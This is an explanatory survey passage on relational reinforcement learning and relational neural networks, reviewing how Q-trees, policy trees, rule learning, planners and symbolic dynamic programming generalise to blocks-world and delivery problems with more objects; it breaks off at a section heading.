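# Relational reinforcement learning and relational neural networks: generalising to different numbers of objects

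## What does it take to generalise across numbers of objects?

In relational reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in a world made up of objects and the relations between them. Relational neural networks apply one learned function to every object, or to every pair of objects, so the same network can take in scenes with different numbers of objects. Researchers in both areas want a solution learned on a few objects to keep working when there are many. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, give the example of a robot that has learned to handle a few plates and then has to fill a dishwasher. Ordinary learning methods do badly at this, in large part because of how they represent the problem.

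### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives the current state, chooses an action, and gets back the next state and a number called the reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The agent has to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time.

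Most methods go about this by way of predictions. The value function V(s) of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows that policy:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose every move brings a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, and γ is 0.9. A state one move from the goal has value −1, and a state two moves away has value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can choose the action with the highest value without further planning.

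Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate of Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the simplest version, a table stores one estimate for each pair of state and action, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others.

### The blocks world

The blocks world is a classic test problem for planning and learning. It consists of a table and some blocks of equal size, each standing either on the table or on one other block. A block is clear when nothing stands on it. The only action, move(X,Y), takes a clear block X and puts it on Y, which is either another clear block or the table, which always has room. Many researchers use a version with a robot hand, which splits a move into picking up and putting down. The goal may be to build a particular tower or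 just to clear a particular block.

Take four blocks, with c standing on a, and a, b and d on the table. The complete state is:

on(c,a), on(a,table), on(b,table), on(d,table), clear(b), clear(c), clear(d)

A predicate, such as on(X,Y) or clear(X), names a relation or property. Replacing its variables with particular objects gives a ground atom, such as on(c,a). A state can be written as a list of the ground atoms that are true in it, and any ground atom not on the list is false.

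The number of states grows far faster than the number of blocks. A row of n blocks can be ordered in n! ways and cut into k towers at any k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. Dividing the number of combinations by k!, because the towers' positions on the table don't matter, gives the number of states with k towers. Summing over k from 1 to n gives the total. Three blocks have 13 states: six with a single tower, six with a pair and a block on its own, and one with each block directly on the table.

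| Blocks | Possible ground atoms | Possible moves | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 73 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 501 |
| 10 | 110 | 100 | 58,941,091 |

An agent that learns with a table would need a separate estimate for every legal move in each of those 59 million states. Yet the solution hardly changes with the number of blocks. The agent can clear block a by repeatedly removing the top block of a's tower until nothing is on a. Karia and Srivastava (2022), in *Relational Abstractions for Generalized Reinforcement Learning on Symbolic Problems*, make the same point with a network of n computers that crash at random. There are 2ⁿ patterns of running and crashed machines, but a very good policy is to reboot any computer that is down and otherwise do nothing.

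As far as anyone knows, planning in general is computationally intractable. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) nevertheless found simple policies for many domains, with any number of objects. They also concluded that a network of fixed size probably cannot solve the general case of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse.

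### Names and variables

The usual way to feed a state to a learning algorithm is to list all possible ground atoms in a fixed order and write 1 or 0 for each. The four-block state becomes a string of 20 digits. In this propositional description, On(c,a) is only a column label, and the algorithm cannot use the fact that the label mentions c and a.

A first-order description keeps the internal structure of each atom and uses variables to stand for objects. In *Relational Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, van Otterlo gives the example of a book being on the table. In propositional terms, this becomes "book 1 is on the table, or book 2 is on the table", and so on to the last book. In first-order terms, it becomes "there is some x such that x is a book on the table". Adding another book adds a clause to the propositional sentence but leaves the first-order sentence unchanged. Researchers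 call a statement or computation lifted when it uses variables in this way instead of listing the objects.

Adding a fifth block, e, to a problem that an agent has learned from strings of 20 digits lengthens the state to 30 digits, and the network has no inputs for the extra ten. If it has one output for each move, it is also nine outputs short. An engineer could include spare inputs from the start and fill them with zeros, but a weight on an input that is always zero gets no correction during training, so it still has its initial value when e appears. The agent may have learned thoroughly what to do when c stands on a, but none of that carries over to e standing on a, because nothing in the string marks the two situations as alike.

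The order of the columns causes trouble even when the number of blocks stays the same, because the choice of which block to call a is arbitrary. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the centre of mass of a solar system. A plain network that has learned the answer for the planets in one order may not give the same answer for another order. In the worst case, it has to learn each of the n! orders separately, which for ten objects means 3,628,800 orders.

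A fixed-length list fails to generalise when it has a place for each named object, but the fixed length itself is not the problem. Karia and Srivastava also use a vector of constant length, but its entries are things like the number of computers now running, so its length depends on the number of features and not on the number of machines. Some detail is lost, because states with the same counts look identical. An older idea is to describe objects by their relation to the agent, as in "the thing in my hand", which avoids names. Van Otterlo reviews experiments from 2002 in which Finney and colleagues tried this on the task of picking up a green block, using an agent with markers that it could move from block to block. With a neural network as the learner, the agent did worse than with the full propositional description. With a decision-tree learner, it did better than with the full description,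 though still not as well as with the network. Having to learn where to look made exploration harder, and adding blocks increased the number of places a marker could go.

### One description for every instance

Fern, Yoon and Givan (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, give the standard definition of a relational MDP, which has finite sets of objects, predicates and action types. A state is a set of ground atoms, and an action is an action type applied to particular objects, such as putdown(a). They also put the goal inside the state by giving each predicate a goal version, so gclear(b) means that b should be clear. The agent has reached the goal when, for every goal atom such as gclear(b), the state also contains the corresponding ordinary atom, clear(b). Until then, each action typically has a cost of 1.

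Karia and Srivastava distinguish domain from instance more explicitly. The domain consists of the predicates and action types. An instance adds the objects and a starting state, and its size is the number of objects. A policy that uses only the domain's predicates and action types applies to every instance.

Fern and colleagues show what such a policy looks like for a domain in which the goal is always to clear the red blocks:

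- If you are holding a block, put it down.
- Otherwise, pick up a clear block that is somewhere above a red block.

These two rules solve any instance in the domain. "Somewhere above" covers a chain of "on" relations of any length, so the rules also work for taller towers. A cruder policy that unstacks everything onto the table would work without this phrase, but it wastes moves. Learning rules like these from reward alone is much harder than writing them by hand.

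Fern and colleagues argue that in relational domains a good policy is often much easier to state compactly than its value function. The reward scheme above suggests one reason. With γ at 0.9, a state four moves from the goal has value −3.44 under the best policy, and a state ten moves away has value −6.51. A value function trained only on problems of up to four moves was never trained to output a value that low, whereas the two rules for the red blocks stay the same.

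### What "more objects" can mean

Suppose the goal is to clear block a, and block b is on top of it. One move solves this problem. The problem can grow in at least three ways, which have quite different requirements.

If we put ten more blocks on the table, making twelve, one move is still enough, so the agent only has to ignore the irrelevant blocks.

Another task has ten separate towers of two blocks, and the goal is to clear every bottom block. This takes ten moves, in any order. The plan is longer, but each part is a problem the agent has already learned to solve.

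If ten blocks are stacked above a in a single tower, clearing a also takes ten moves, but only one order is possible. Mao and colleagues describe this with a rule: to clear a block, a solver must first clear the block on top of it, then make sure the hand is free, then lift that block off. Clearing the upper block is a goal of the same kind, so the rule has to call itself again for each block further up. By their analysis, the number of conditions a solver must protect at any one time in the blocks world stays constant however many blocks there are. But a network that carries out the search may still need more layers as the number of objects grows.

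An agent can handle any number of objects when the number grows in one way, but fail when it grows in another. For example, the policy "move any clear block that stands directly on a target block" still works with a thousand irrelevant blocks and a thousand two-block towers. But it gets stuck on a three-block tower with the target at the bottom, because the block on the target is covered by another block that the policy doesn't move.

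Some experiments separate these kinds of growth. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) built a game called Box-World, in which each key opens one box, most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. The designer can set the number of boxes on the path to the gem separately from the number and length of dead-end branches. The researchers trained agents on paths of up to four boxes, then tested them without further training on paths of six, eight and ten. An agent with a relational module solved more than 88% of the levels at each length. An agent without one solved 5% at length six and none at eight or ten. The room stayed the same size in pixels throughout, so a change in input size can't explain the second agent's failure. The result is evidence about longer chains of dependence, but it doesn't show how either agent would cope with far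 more dead ends than it had met in training.

Eight years later, Mattes and colleagues report similarly uneven results in simulated robot manipulation. They trained their system on at most nine cubes and tested it on up to thirty. With thirty cubes, it completed 90% of the attempts to lay them out in a line, 48% of the attempts to build towers three high, 8% of the attempts to build a pyramid, and none of the attempts to build towers six high. With the number of cubes fixed, success was lowest where cubes rest on many others, which fits the idea that dependence between cubes matters more than their number.

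Physical accidents complicate the comparison, though. In the three-high task, the chance of placing the chosen cube stayed between 0.75 and 0.84 as the number of cubes changed, but the average number of finished cubes knocked out of place per attempt rose from 0.17 with three cubes to 0.64 with thirty. A symbolic blocks world has no such accidents, so applying results from one setting to the other requires some care.

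### With and without further learning

Zero-shot size generalisation means performing well on instance sizes not seen in training, without further learning. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) require that the agent neither train on the test instances nor receive any data from them beforehand, whereas research on transfer learning generally allows some extra training. They also distinguish productivity, the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training, from systematicity, the ability to recombine familiar parts. For example, an agent trained on four blocks shows systematicity if it builds new arrangements of them, but testing its productivity requires more blocks or a more complex structure.

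Karia and Srivastava tested for both zero-shot transfer and faster learning. Their agent learns a lifted Q-function on a small instance and uses it to initialise a Q-table for a larger one, which ordinary Q-learning then corrects. They report that this often cut the experience needed on larger problems by several orders of magnitude. Under standard conditions, tabular Q-learning converges to the right values from any starting point, so the evidence of transfer is the agent's score on the large instance before any new learning and the amount of experience it saves afterwards, rather than its eventual score.

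Curricula make it even harder to tell training results from zero-shot results. Karia and Srivastava had their agent solve a small problem, then a slightly larger one, and so on. If such a curriculum goes up to ten blocks, the score at ten blocks is a training result, and the zero-shot test begins at eleven.

The gap between training and test scores is not enough to show whether an agent generalises. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that performs at chance on both has a gap of zero. They add that test problems from a different distribution may simply be harder or easier, which could be true of larger instances. Coverage, the share of test problems solved within the stated limits, is more informative when researchers report it separately for each instance size and compare it with another method's coverage on the same problems.

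### Relational inductive bias

Small examples alone do not determine what an agent should do in a large instance. Everything an agent has seen with four blocks is consistent with both the policy "take the top block off the tower above a" and the policy "do that if there are at most four blocks, and otherwise do nothing". Something other than the data has to favour the first policy, which also works with more blocks. Battaglia and colleagues use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data.

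A relational inductive bias is a built-in preference for solutions expressed through entities and their relations. Battaglia and colleagues used the phrase for constraints on how entities interact in a learning process, but said this was not a formal definition. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines it formally as an assumption, written as a graph, about which members of a set of entities are related. A fully connected network has very little relational bias because any input may affect any output through its own weight.

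Logical rules and relational networks get their bias in different ways. A rule language with variables but no names for individual blocks cannot express a rule that holds only for block c. A network that applies the same weights to every block must treat blocks with the same properties and relations alike. In both cases, what the agent learns about one block applies to every other block that fits the same description, including blocks absent during training.

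The same restriction can do harm. Battaglia and colleagues warn that a bias that does not match the problem can constrain the learner too much and lead to worse solutions. Suppose block c is glued to the table and no predicate records this. A plain network with a column for c can learn to leave it alone, but a relational learner that treats c like any other block will keep trying to pick it up.

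## How can an agent learn rules that apply to any number of objects?

In 2001, Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens combined Q-learning with inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. They called the combination relational reinforcement learning. Like an ordinary Q-learning agent, theirs starts without knowing what its actions do, but it stores what it learns in a tree of logical tests instead of a table with one entry per state and action. The tests contain variables, so the same tree can estimate the value of a move whether there are three blocks or ten.

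### From an episode to a Q-tree

The agent begins by running an episode, which means acting until it reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is on(a,b), and three blocks stand in one tower with a at the bottom, b in the middle and c on top. The move that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The episode then looks like this:

| State before the move | Move | Q-value |
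|---|---|---|
| c on b, b on a, a on the table | move(c,table) | 0.81 |
| b on a, a and c on the table | move(b,c) | 0.9 |
| b on c, a and c on the table | move(a,b) | 1.0 |

The last move earns 1, and each earlier move is worth 0.9 times the one after it.

An untrained agent doesn't have these values yet, so it labels each move with the usual Q-learning estimate. After the first episode, only the final move has the right label, and correct values spread back to earlier moves over later episodes.

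The agent then fits a logical regression tree to the labelled moves. A regression tree predicts a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and each leaf holds the average of the training labels that ended up there. In a logical tree, the questions are about variables. Here A and B stand for the two blocks in the goal, D for the block the agent is about to move, and E for its destination. Two questions are enough to reproduce the episode:

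- Is A clear? If so, predict 1.0.
- If not, is E a clear block? If so, predict 0.9, and otherwise 0.81.

This small tree is wrong about many other moves. For example, it gives a value of 1.0 to any move the agent makes while A is clear, even a pointless one. As more episodes provide counterexamples, the learner adds questions to the tree. Each time, it chooses the question from a permitted set that best separates high labels from low ones. Researchers call the result a Q-tree.

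Džeroski and colleagues then added a step in which the agent used the Q-tree to score all the legal moves in every state it had visited. The agent labelled the highest-scoring moves "optimal" and the rest "non-optimal", then learned a new logical tree, the policy tree, which contains no numbers and predicts only this label.

### The test on three to ten blocks

The experiments used three goals, and each has an optimal rule that doesn't depend on the number of blocks:

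- To unstack everything, move any clear block that isn't on the table to the table.
- To stack everything into one tower, move a clear block from another tower onto the tallest one.
- To achieve on(a,b), move a onto b if both are clear. Otherwise, take a clear block that is above a or b and put it on the table.

The researchers trained agents on three, four or five blocks and tested them from 156 starting states with three to ten blocks. They measured how often the agents reached the goal in the fewest possible moves.

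With Q-trees learned on three blocks, the share of optimal plans levelled off at 20–40%. Policy trees for stacking and unstacking came close to optimal when the agent had trained on four or five blocks. The policies for on(a,b) stayed suboptimal.

### Why the policy tree transfers better

Larger problems can have Q-values outside the range a learner saw in training. In unstacking, when k blocks are not yet on the table, the best move has a Q-value of 0.9 to the power k − 1. With three blocks, this value is always 1.0 or 0.9. With ten blocks in one tower, k is 9 and the value is 0.43.

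Errors in the predicted values are harmless as long as the best move still has the highest prediction. A Q-tree can fail to preserve this ranking because its questions have to describe both how far away the goal is and how good the move is. Wasting a move by putting a block on another tower multiplies the value by 0.9, so at k = 9 the wasted move has a value of 0.39 and the best move 0.43. If the tree's questions don't separate these two moves, both get the same prediction from the same leaf, and the agent can't use the predictions to choose between them.

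A policy tree avoids this problem. Moving a clear block from a tower to the table is optimal whether two or nine blocks remain, so one leaf covers all these cases. The policy tree gets its labels from the Q-tree, but only at the training size, where the Q-tree has had data to learn from.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, Fern, Yoon and Givan reviewed several years of attempts to learn value functions using regression trees, methods that compare new states with stored ones, and graph kernels, which measure how similar two graphs are. They reported that none of these value functions had generalised well across numbers of objects, and that Q-trees tended to be much larger than policy trees.

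The best action can depend on size too. Suppose an agent could take a reward of 0.5 immediately or clear a tower for a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, clearing the tower is better if it takes seven moves or fewer, and the immediate reward is better if it takes eight or more. A policy for this problem would have to count the moves needed. The blocks-world goals don't require this comparison, which is partly why the policy trees did well.

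Small training problems can also fail to show which rule is right. When an agent is stacking three blocks into a single tower, at most one tower has more than one block, so "move onto the tallest tower" and "move onto any block that stands on another block" recommend the same moves. Four blocks can form two towers of two, but these are equally tall, so the rules still agree. They first differ with five blocks, when a tower of three stands next to a tower of two. With fewer blocks, the learner's inductive bias determines which rule it learns.

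### What the designer supplies

Part of that bias comes from background knowledge, the facts and definitions a person gives the learner in advance. Another part is declarative bias, the designer's list of the questions a tree may contain.

In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning through Goal- and Policy Parametrization*, Driessens, Ramon and Croonenborghs show that how well a policy generalises can depend on a single predicate. They present a policy tree for the goal on(A,B) that works with any number of blocks. It tests whether A and B are clear and whether the blocks involved in the move are above them. They had to supply the predicate above(X,Y) to get this tree. With only clear and on, the same program can still find an optimal policy for its training problems, but that policy doesn't transfer as easily to other numbers of blocks.

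A rule that expresses "C is above A" using only "on" needs a separate case for each possible number of blocks between them. In a world of three blocks, there are two cases: C is directly on A, or C is on a block that is on A. A tower of ten blocks has nine cases, and an agent trained on three blocks has never seen seven of them. The predicate "above" covers them all because its definition is recursive: X is above Y if X is on Y, or if X is on some block that is above Y. When a person supplies this definition, the agent only has to learn when to use the predicate, because the definition already handles taller towers.

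Džeroski and colleagues improved performance on on(a,b) by adding a predicate that counts the blocks above a given block. If a and b are in different towers, the number of moves needed to put a on b is the number of blocks above a, plus the number above b, plus one. The new predicate therefore gave the learner most of the information in a Q-value. Jiang and Luo (2019) observe in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* that most systems of this kind received hand-written auxiliary predicates, such as ones for counting blocks.

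Methods without trees have a similar dependence. Some store past examples and predict a new state's value from the most similar ones, using a measure of distance between relational states. Driessens and colleagues remark that designing a suitable distance is not very different from defining background predicates such as "above".

The learned rules also apply only to goals with the same structure. A tree for on(A,B) works for any two blocks, but not for building one tall tower. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the three goals used in 2001 trivial compared with its own setting, in which any arrangement of blocks can be the goal. It acknowledges that the earlier work achieved some generalisation from three to ten blocks, but with a specialised policy for each goal.

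Training time was another obstacle. Learning to stack took 6.25 minutes with three blocks, 62.4 minutes with four and 306 minutes with five. Computers are much faster now, but the growth still matters. From three blocks to five, the time rose 49-fold while the number of states rose 39-fold, from 13 to 501. A finished tree could be applied to ten blocks because it used variables, but training on ten blocks was still impractical. Training was slow partly because the program relearned its tree from stored examples after every episode. Driessens and other colleagues published an incremental version the same year.

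### Searching for a policy directly

If policies transfer better than value functions, an agent might do well to learn a policy directly, without a value function. Fern and colleagues did this using a language for describing sets of objects. The two-line policy for clearing red blocks in the previous section is written in that language.

The language builds descriptions from the domain's predicates. One of its operators follows a relation for any number of steps, so "above" needs no separate definition. The language also adds a predicate for each relation that holds both now and in the goal. Together, these can describe the blocks in well-constructed towers, where each block and everything beneath it are in their final positions. Another short description picks out the blocks that belong on top of such a tower. A policy is an ordered list of rules that apply an action to objects that fit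 such descriptions, and the agent follows the first rule that permits a legal action.

Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent uses a simulator to try every legal action from each sampled state, following its current policy after each one. The average results show which actions would improve on the current policy. In the second step, a search program builds a list of rules that chooses high-scoring actions across all the sampled states. It adds one condition at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. The new list becomes the current policy, and the cycle repeats.

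This method needs a simulator that can restart from any state, whereas the 2001 agent learned from experience it couldn't rewind. It also needs an initial policy that sometimes succeeds, but random moves almost never solve a random problem with 20 blocks. Fern and colleagues therefore created easy problems by taking a few random actions from a starting state and making the result the goal. In the blocks world, they began with four random actions and moved on to 14, 54 and 334. After eight rounds, the policy solved all 100 test problems made with 10,000 random actions. Each round took about five hours.

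They then tested the policies on standard benchmark problems, many of them larger, with 100 problems per size and 100 seconds for each problem. For comparison, they ran FF, a leading planner of the time that searches for a solution to each problem separately.

| Domain | Training size | Test size | Solved by learned policy | Solved by FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 20 blocks | 50 blocks | 100% | 28% |
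| Briefcase (transport) | 10 items | 50 items | 100% | 0% |
| Gripper (robot moving balls) | 10 balls | 50 balls | 100% | 100% |
| Schedule (machine shop) | 20 parts | 50 parts | 100% | 100% |
| Elevator | 20 floors, 10 people | 60 floors, 30 people | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 2 cities, 6 packages | 10 cities, 30 packages | 0% | 100% |
| Freecell (card game) | 8 cards | 52 cards | 0% | 47% |

A policy trained on problems with ten blocks solved 95% of problems with fifty blocks, in a version of the blocks world where the blocks are coloured and sometimes fall.

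Problems in Briefcase, Gripper, Schedule and Elevator tend to consist of many fairly independent subproblems with short solutions. Larger instances mostly contain more of these subproblems, which makes them easier to generalise to. The blocks world result is stronger because the order of moves matters and the goals specified positions for all the blocks, whereas the most complex goal in the earlier experiments involved only two blocks.

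Scaling was not the only cause of the two failures. The Freecell policy solved just 36% of standard problems with the same eight cards as in training. Random walks in Freecell often end in positions with no legal moves, so the training goals were unlike those of the real game. In Logistics, a good policy needs the concept of a package on a truck that is already in the package's destination city, which the rule language couldn't express. In one round, the simulated improvements solved 97% of the training problems, but the best list of rules the program could find to imitate them solved only 70%. The learned lists for both domains were long and full of very specific rules, a sign that the learner was covering cases one at a time.

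### Rules learned by gradient descent

Searching through rules one condition at a time is slow and hard to combine with neural networks. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to numerical weights, each in the direction that improves the result. Jiang and Luo used gradient descent to learn rules too.

In their system, every ground atom has a confidence between 0 and 1. A template specifies the general form of a rule, such as how many variables it may have, and the system generates every candidate rule that fits. Each candidate has a weight, and the weights of competing candidates add up to 1. To choose a move, the system applies all the candidates at once, in proportion to their weights. When two rules support the same atom with confidences p and q, the combined confidence is p + q − pq, which is also the probability that at least one of two independent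 events happens. After several rounds of deduction, the system converts the confidences of atoms such as move(a,b) into probabilities of choosing each move. Every step is differentiable, so the system can use the reward to adjust the weights by gradient descent.

If the moves' confidences add up to less than 1, the system spreads the remainder evenly over all moves, including bad ones. The agent can avoid these random moves only by becoming almost certain of its rules. Jiang and Luo found this important for learning rules that people can read and that generalise.

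The agent trained on four blocks and was tested on five, six and seven without further learning. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.02 for each move. The table gives the average score of the learned rules, followed by the best possible score.

| Blocks | Unstack | Stack | on(a,b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (training) | 0.937 / 0.940 | 0.910 / 0.940 | 0.915 / 0.920 |
| 5 | 0.915 / 0.920 | 0.891 / 0.920 | 0.890 / 0.900 |
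| 6 | 0.891 / 0.900 | 0.856 / 0.900 | 0.865 / 0.880 |
| 7 | 0.868 / 0.880 | 0.828 / 0.880 | 0.844 / 0.860 |

The gaps widen slowly because the rules' confidences are slightly below 1. Each step therefore carries a small risk of a random move, and that risk adds up over longer plans.

The scores also overstate how general the stacking rule is. The agent learned to take a single block from the table and put it on any tower at least two blocks high. This rule is flawed, but with only four blocks it cannot be distinguished from the optimal one. The tests with five to seven blocks rarely exposed the flaw because they all started with every block on the table, and from there usually only one tower grows. When all the blocks are on the table, or when no single block is left there, the rule does not apply and the agent moves at random.

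An ordinary neural network scored −0.98 on every test with more blocks, the score for never reaching the goal. But it did about as badly when the researchers swapped two of the original four blocks. It had trained from a single starting state and apparently memorised one sequence of moves, so its blocks-world scores are weak evidence about the effect of adding blocks.

Another of their experiments better separates the problem of new positions from that of a larger grid. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and in one version wind sometimes pushes it off course, so it meets many different positions in training. From three new starting points on the same five-by-five grid, the network scored between 0.84 and 0.92, higher than the logical rules each time. On a six-by-six grid, the network's score fell to −1.11, while the rules scored 0.35 out of a possible 0.75. More varied experience helped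 the network with new positions but not with a larger grid, where the rules also scored much lower than before.

The approach scales poorly because the system keeps a number for every ground atom, and with two-place predicates the count of atoms grows with the square of the number of objects. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* notes that a related method by Payani and Fekri, which took images as input, had been trained and tested only on four and five blocks. In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) attach weights to predicates instead of whole rules, and report that their system scales much better, especially after training.

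### Planners that set subtasks

The systems above each learn one policy for the whole problem, but *RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) divides the work between a planner and a learner. In its main example, a taxi has to take passengers to their destinations on a grid. The planner breaks the job into subtasks, such as picking up passenger 1, dropping off passenger 1 and then picking up passenger 2. The learner only has to learn how to drive the taxi for each type of subtask.

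To keep the learner's problem small, a person writes down which facts influence which others. When the taxi is picking up passenger 1, the only relevant facts are the locations of the taxi and passenger 1, and whether passenger 1 is already in the taxi. The program removes everything else from the state and replaces the passenger's name with a generic one. The learner then receives the same kind of state for every passenger, however many there are, so ordinary Q-learning with a table is enough. If the person's statements are correct, the best policy for the reduced state is also best for the subtask in the full state. The whole journey may still be inefficient, for example if the planner serves the passengers in a poor order.

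Kokel and colleagues trained a taxi agent with one passenger, and it then handled two and three without further learning. The passengers rode one at a time in a fixed order, so each extra passenger repeated a familiar problem. In a version of Box-World, a game of keys and locked boxes, they transferred policies from one box to two and continued training. They also tried Q-trees, which did not reach an optimal policy within the same number of steps. They suspect this was because Q-trees are designed for a fixed goal, whereas the goals in these tasks varied.

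*Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several taxis working at once. The planner now also decides which taxi takes which passenger, and neural networks replace the tables. After training on two passengers, the system could not transport four zero-shot, but it learned to do so in under half a million further steps, compared with three million from scratch.

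Standard multi-agent methods almost never succeeded on the taxi tasks, even after three million steps. A network that received the full state along with a description of each taxi's plan also almost never succeeded. This suggests that removing irrelevant facts matters more than providing the plan, although each description was compressed into four numbers and may have lost much of its content.

Both systems generalise mostly because of the planner and its knowledge. People wrote the rules for splitting up tasks and the statements about relevance, and Prabhakar and colleagues leave automating the relevance statements to future work. They also warn that the planner's search grows exponentially with the number of agents and types of subtask, so some of the difficulty of large problems has moved from the learner to the planner.

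### Rules from small problems as advice for larger ones

A rule learned on a small problem may be partly wrong on a larger one and still be useful as advice. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such rules to guide a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. In their DoorKey task, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door of the same colour and reach a goal square. Other researchers had learned the three rules used as advice on a five-by-five grid with one key and one door. One is to pick up a key if it matches the door's colour and the agent isn't carrying anything.

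When the agent explores during training, it is more likely to try an action that the rules recommend. When it uses its Q-values, it first multiplies each one by 1 + εw, where w is 0.8 for recommended actions and 0.2 for the others. Here ε is the probability of exploring, which falls from 1 to 0.3 over the course of training.

Suppose the network gives a recommended action a value of 0.50 and another action 0.60. At the start, the adjusted values are 0.90 and 0.72, so the agent follows the rule. Once ε has fallen to 0.3, they are 0.62 and 0.64, so the agent follows the network. The rules can still decide between actions with nearly equal network values, but when those values clearly differ, the agent now follows the network.

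Veronese and colleagues trained a network on each larger map for three to ten million steps, so their results show how much the rules help learning, not how far the rules generalise by themselves. On an eight-by-eight grid with one key, the rules made little difference. A map with one key has no wrong key to pick up, so the rule about colours is valuable only when there are several. With two or four keys, the agent guided by the rules earned more than twice the return of an ordinary DQN. The guided agent also did best on a sixteen-by-sixteen grid with one or two keys, but every method did poorly on that grid with four keys.

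The agent's performance also depends on how much weight it gives to the actions the rules recommend. Performance dropped when the researchers lowered this weight to 0.5 or less, because the agent gained little from the advice, and when they raised it close to 1, because the agent relied too heavily on rules from a simpler version of the task.

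## Can one solution be computed for every number of objects?

The agents in the previous section learned rules from examples, so nobody could be sure in advance that the rules would work with more objects. An agent that already knows what each action does can calculate a solution instead. Value iteration, the standard method, starts from the immediate rewards and repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states the agent can reach in one move. After n rounds, each value includes all the reward the agent can expect within n moves. But value iteration needs a list of states, so adding one box means starting again with a much longer list.

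In *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs*, Boutilier, Reiter and Price (2001) showed how to do the same calculation with logical formulas. Each formula describes a class of states with the same value, and the program never lists individual states or actions.

### One round, worked through

*Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (Joshi and Khardon, 2014) describes a relational MDP with boxes, trucks and cities. If box B and truck T are in the same city, the action load(B,T) puts the box on the truck with probability 0.8, and otherwise nothing changes.

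To keep the example short, suppose the agent earns 10 in every state where some box is on some truck. Trucks can drive from any city to any other without fail, and γ is 0.9. The value function starts out equal to the reward, so it is 10 if on(B,T) holds for some B and T, and 0 otherwise. One round of symbolic dynamic programming then has four steps:

1. Regress the value function through each possible outcome of each action. Regression means working out what must be true before an action for a condition to hold after it. If load(B,T) succeeds, some box will be on a truck provided that B and T were in the same city or some box was already on a truck. If it fails, some box will be on a truck only if one was there already.
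2. Combine the outcomes by probability. Suppose no box is on a truck yet and B and T are in the same city. The expected value of the next state is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which discounting reduces to 7.2. If some box is already on a truck, the value is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.
3. Maximise over the objects. The result so far depends on which B and T the agent loads. Since it can choose any pair, loading is worth 7.2 whenever there exist a box B, a truck T and a city C such that in(B,C) and in(T,C).
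4. Maximise over the actions. Driving and unloading can't put a box on a truck, so loading is best when no box is on one. If a box is already on a truck, driving leaves it there and is also worth 19.

A second round applies the same steps to this new value function.

| Condition (use the first that holds) | Value after one round | Value after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Some box is on some truck | 19 | 27.1 |
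| Some box and some truck are in the same city | 7.2 | 14.98 |
| Some box is in one city and some truck in another | 0 | 6.48 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

No condition refers to a particular box, truck or city, so the table is correct for any number of them. In this small domain, further rounds change only the numbers in the table.

Sanner and Boutilier (2008), in *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs*, solved a complete delivery task in which the agent earns reward while any box is in Paris. In their version, loading and unloading each succeed with probability 0.9. The optimal policy is a short list, and the agent follows the first rule that applies:

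- If some box is in Paris, do nothing.
- If a box is on a truck in Paris, unload it.
- If a box is on a truck elsewhere, drive the truck to Paris.
- If a box and a truck are in the same city, load the box.
- If a box and a truck are in different cities, drive the truck to the box.

With only three boxes, three cities and two trucks, an ordinary description of this task has over two million states. The program found the general solution in 15.7 seconds.

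### What the guarantee covers

For a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of remaining moves, symbolic dynamic programming produces a value function that is optimal for every instance size. In Joshi and Khardon's example, the same function applies to a problem with 2 cities, 2 trucks and 2 boxes and to one with 100 cities, 1,000 trucks and 2,000 boxes. The optimality is a mathematical result, so it doesn't depend on testing larger instances.

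However, a value function computed for seven moves gives a value of 0 to any state where the nearest reward is eight moves away, and larger instances often need longer plans.

Sanner and Boutilier also give a guarantee for an unlimited horizon. If no state's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/2γ in the latest round, every value is within ε of the optimum, for any number of objects. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of at most 10 per step, 50 rounds are always enough to bring the error below 1, but it is difficult to complete close to that many.

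### Why the formulas grow

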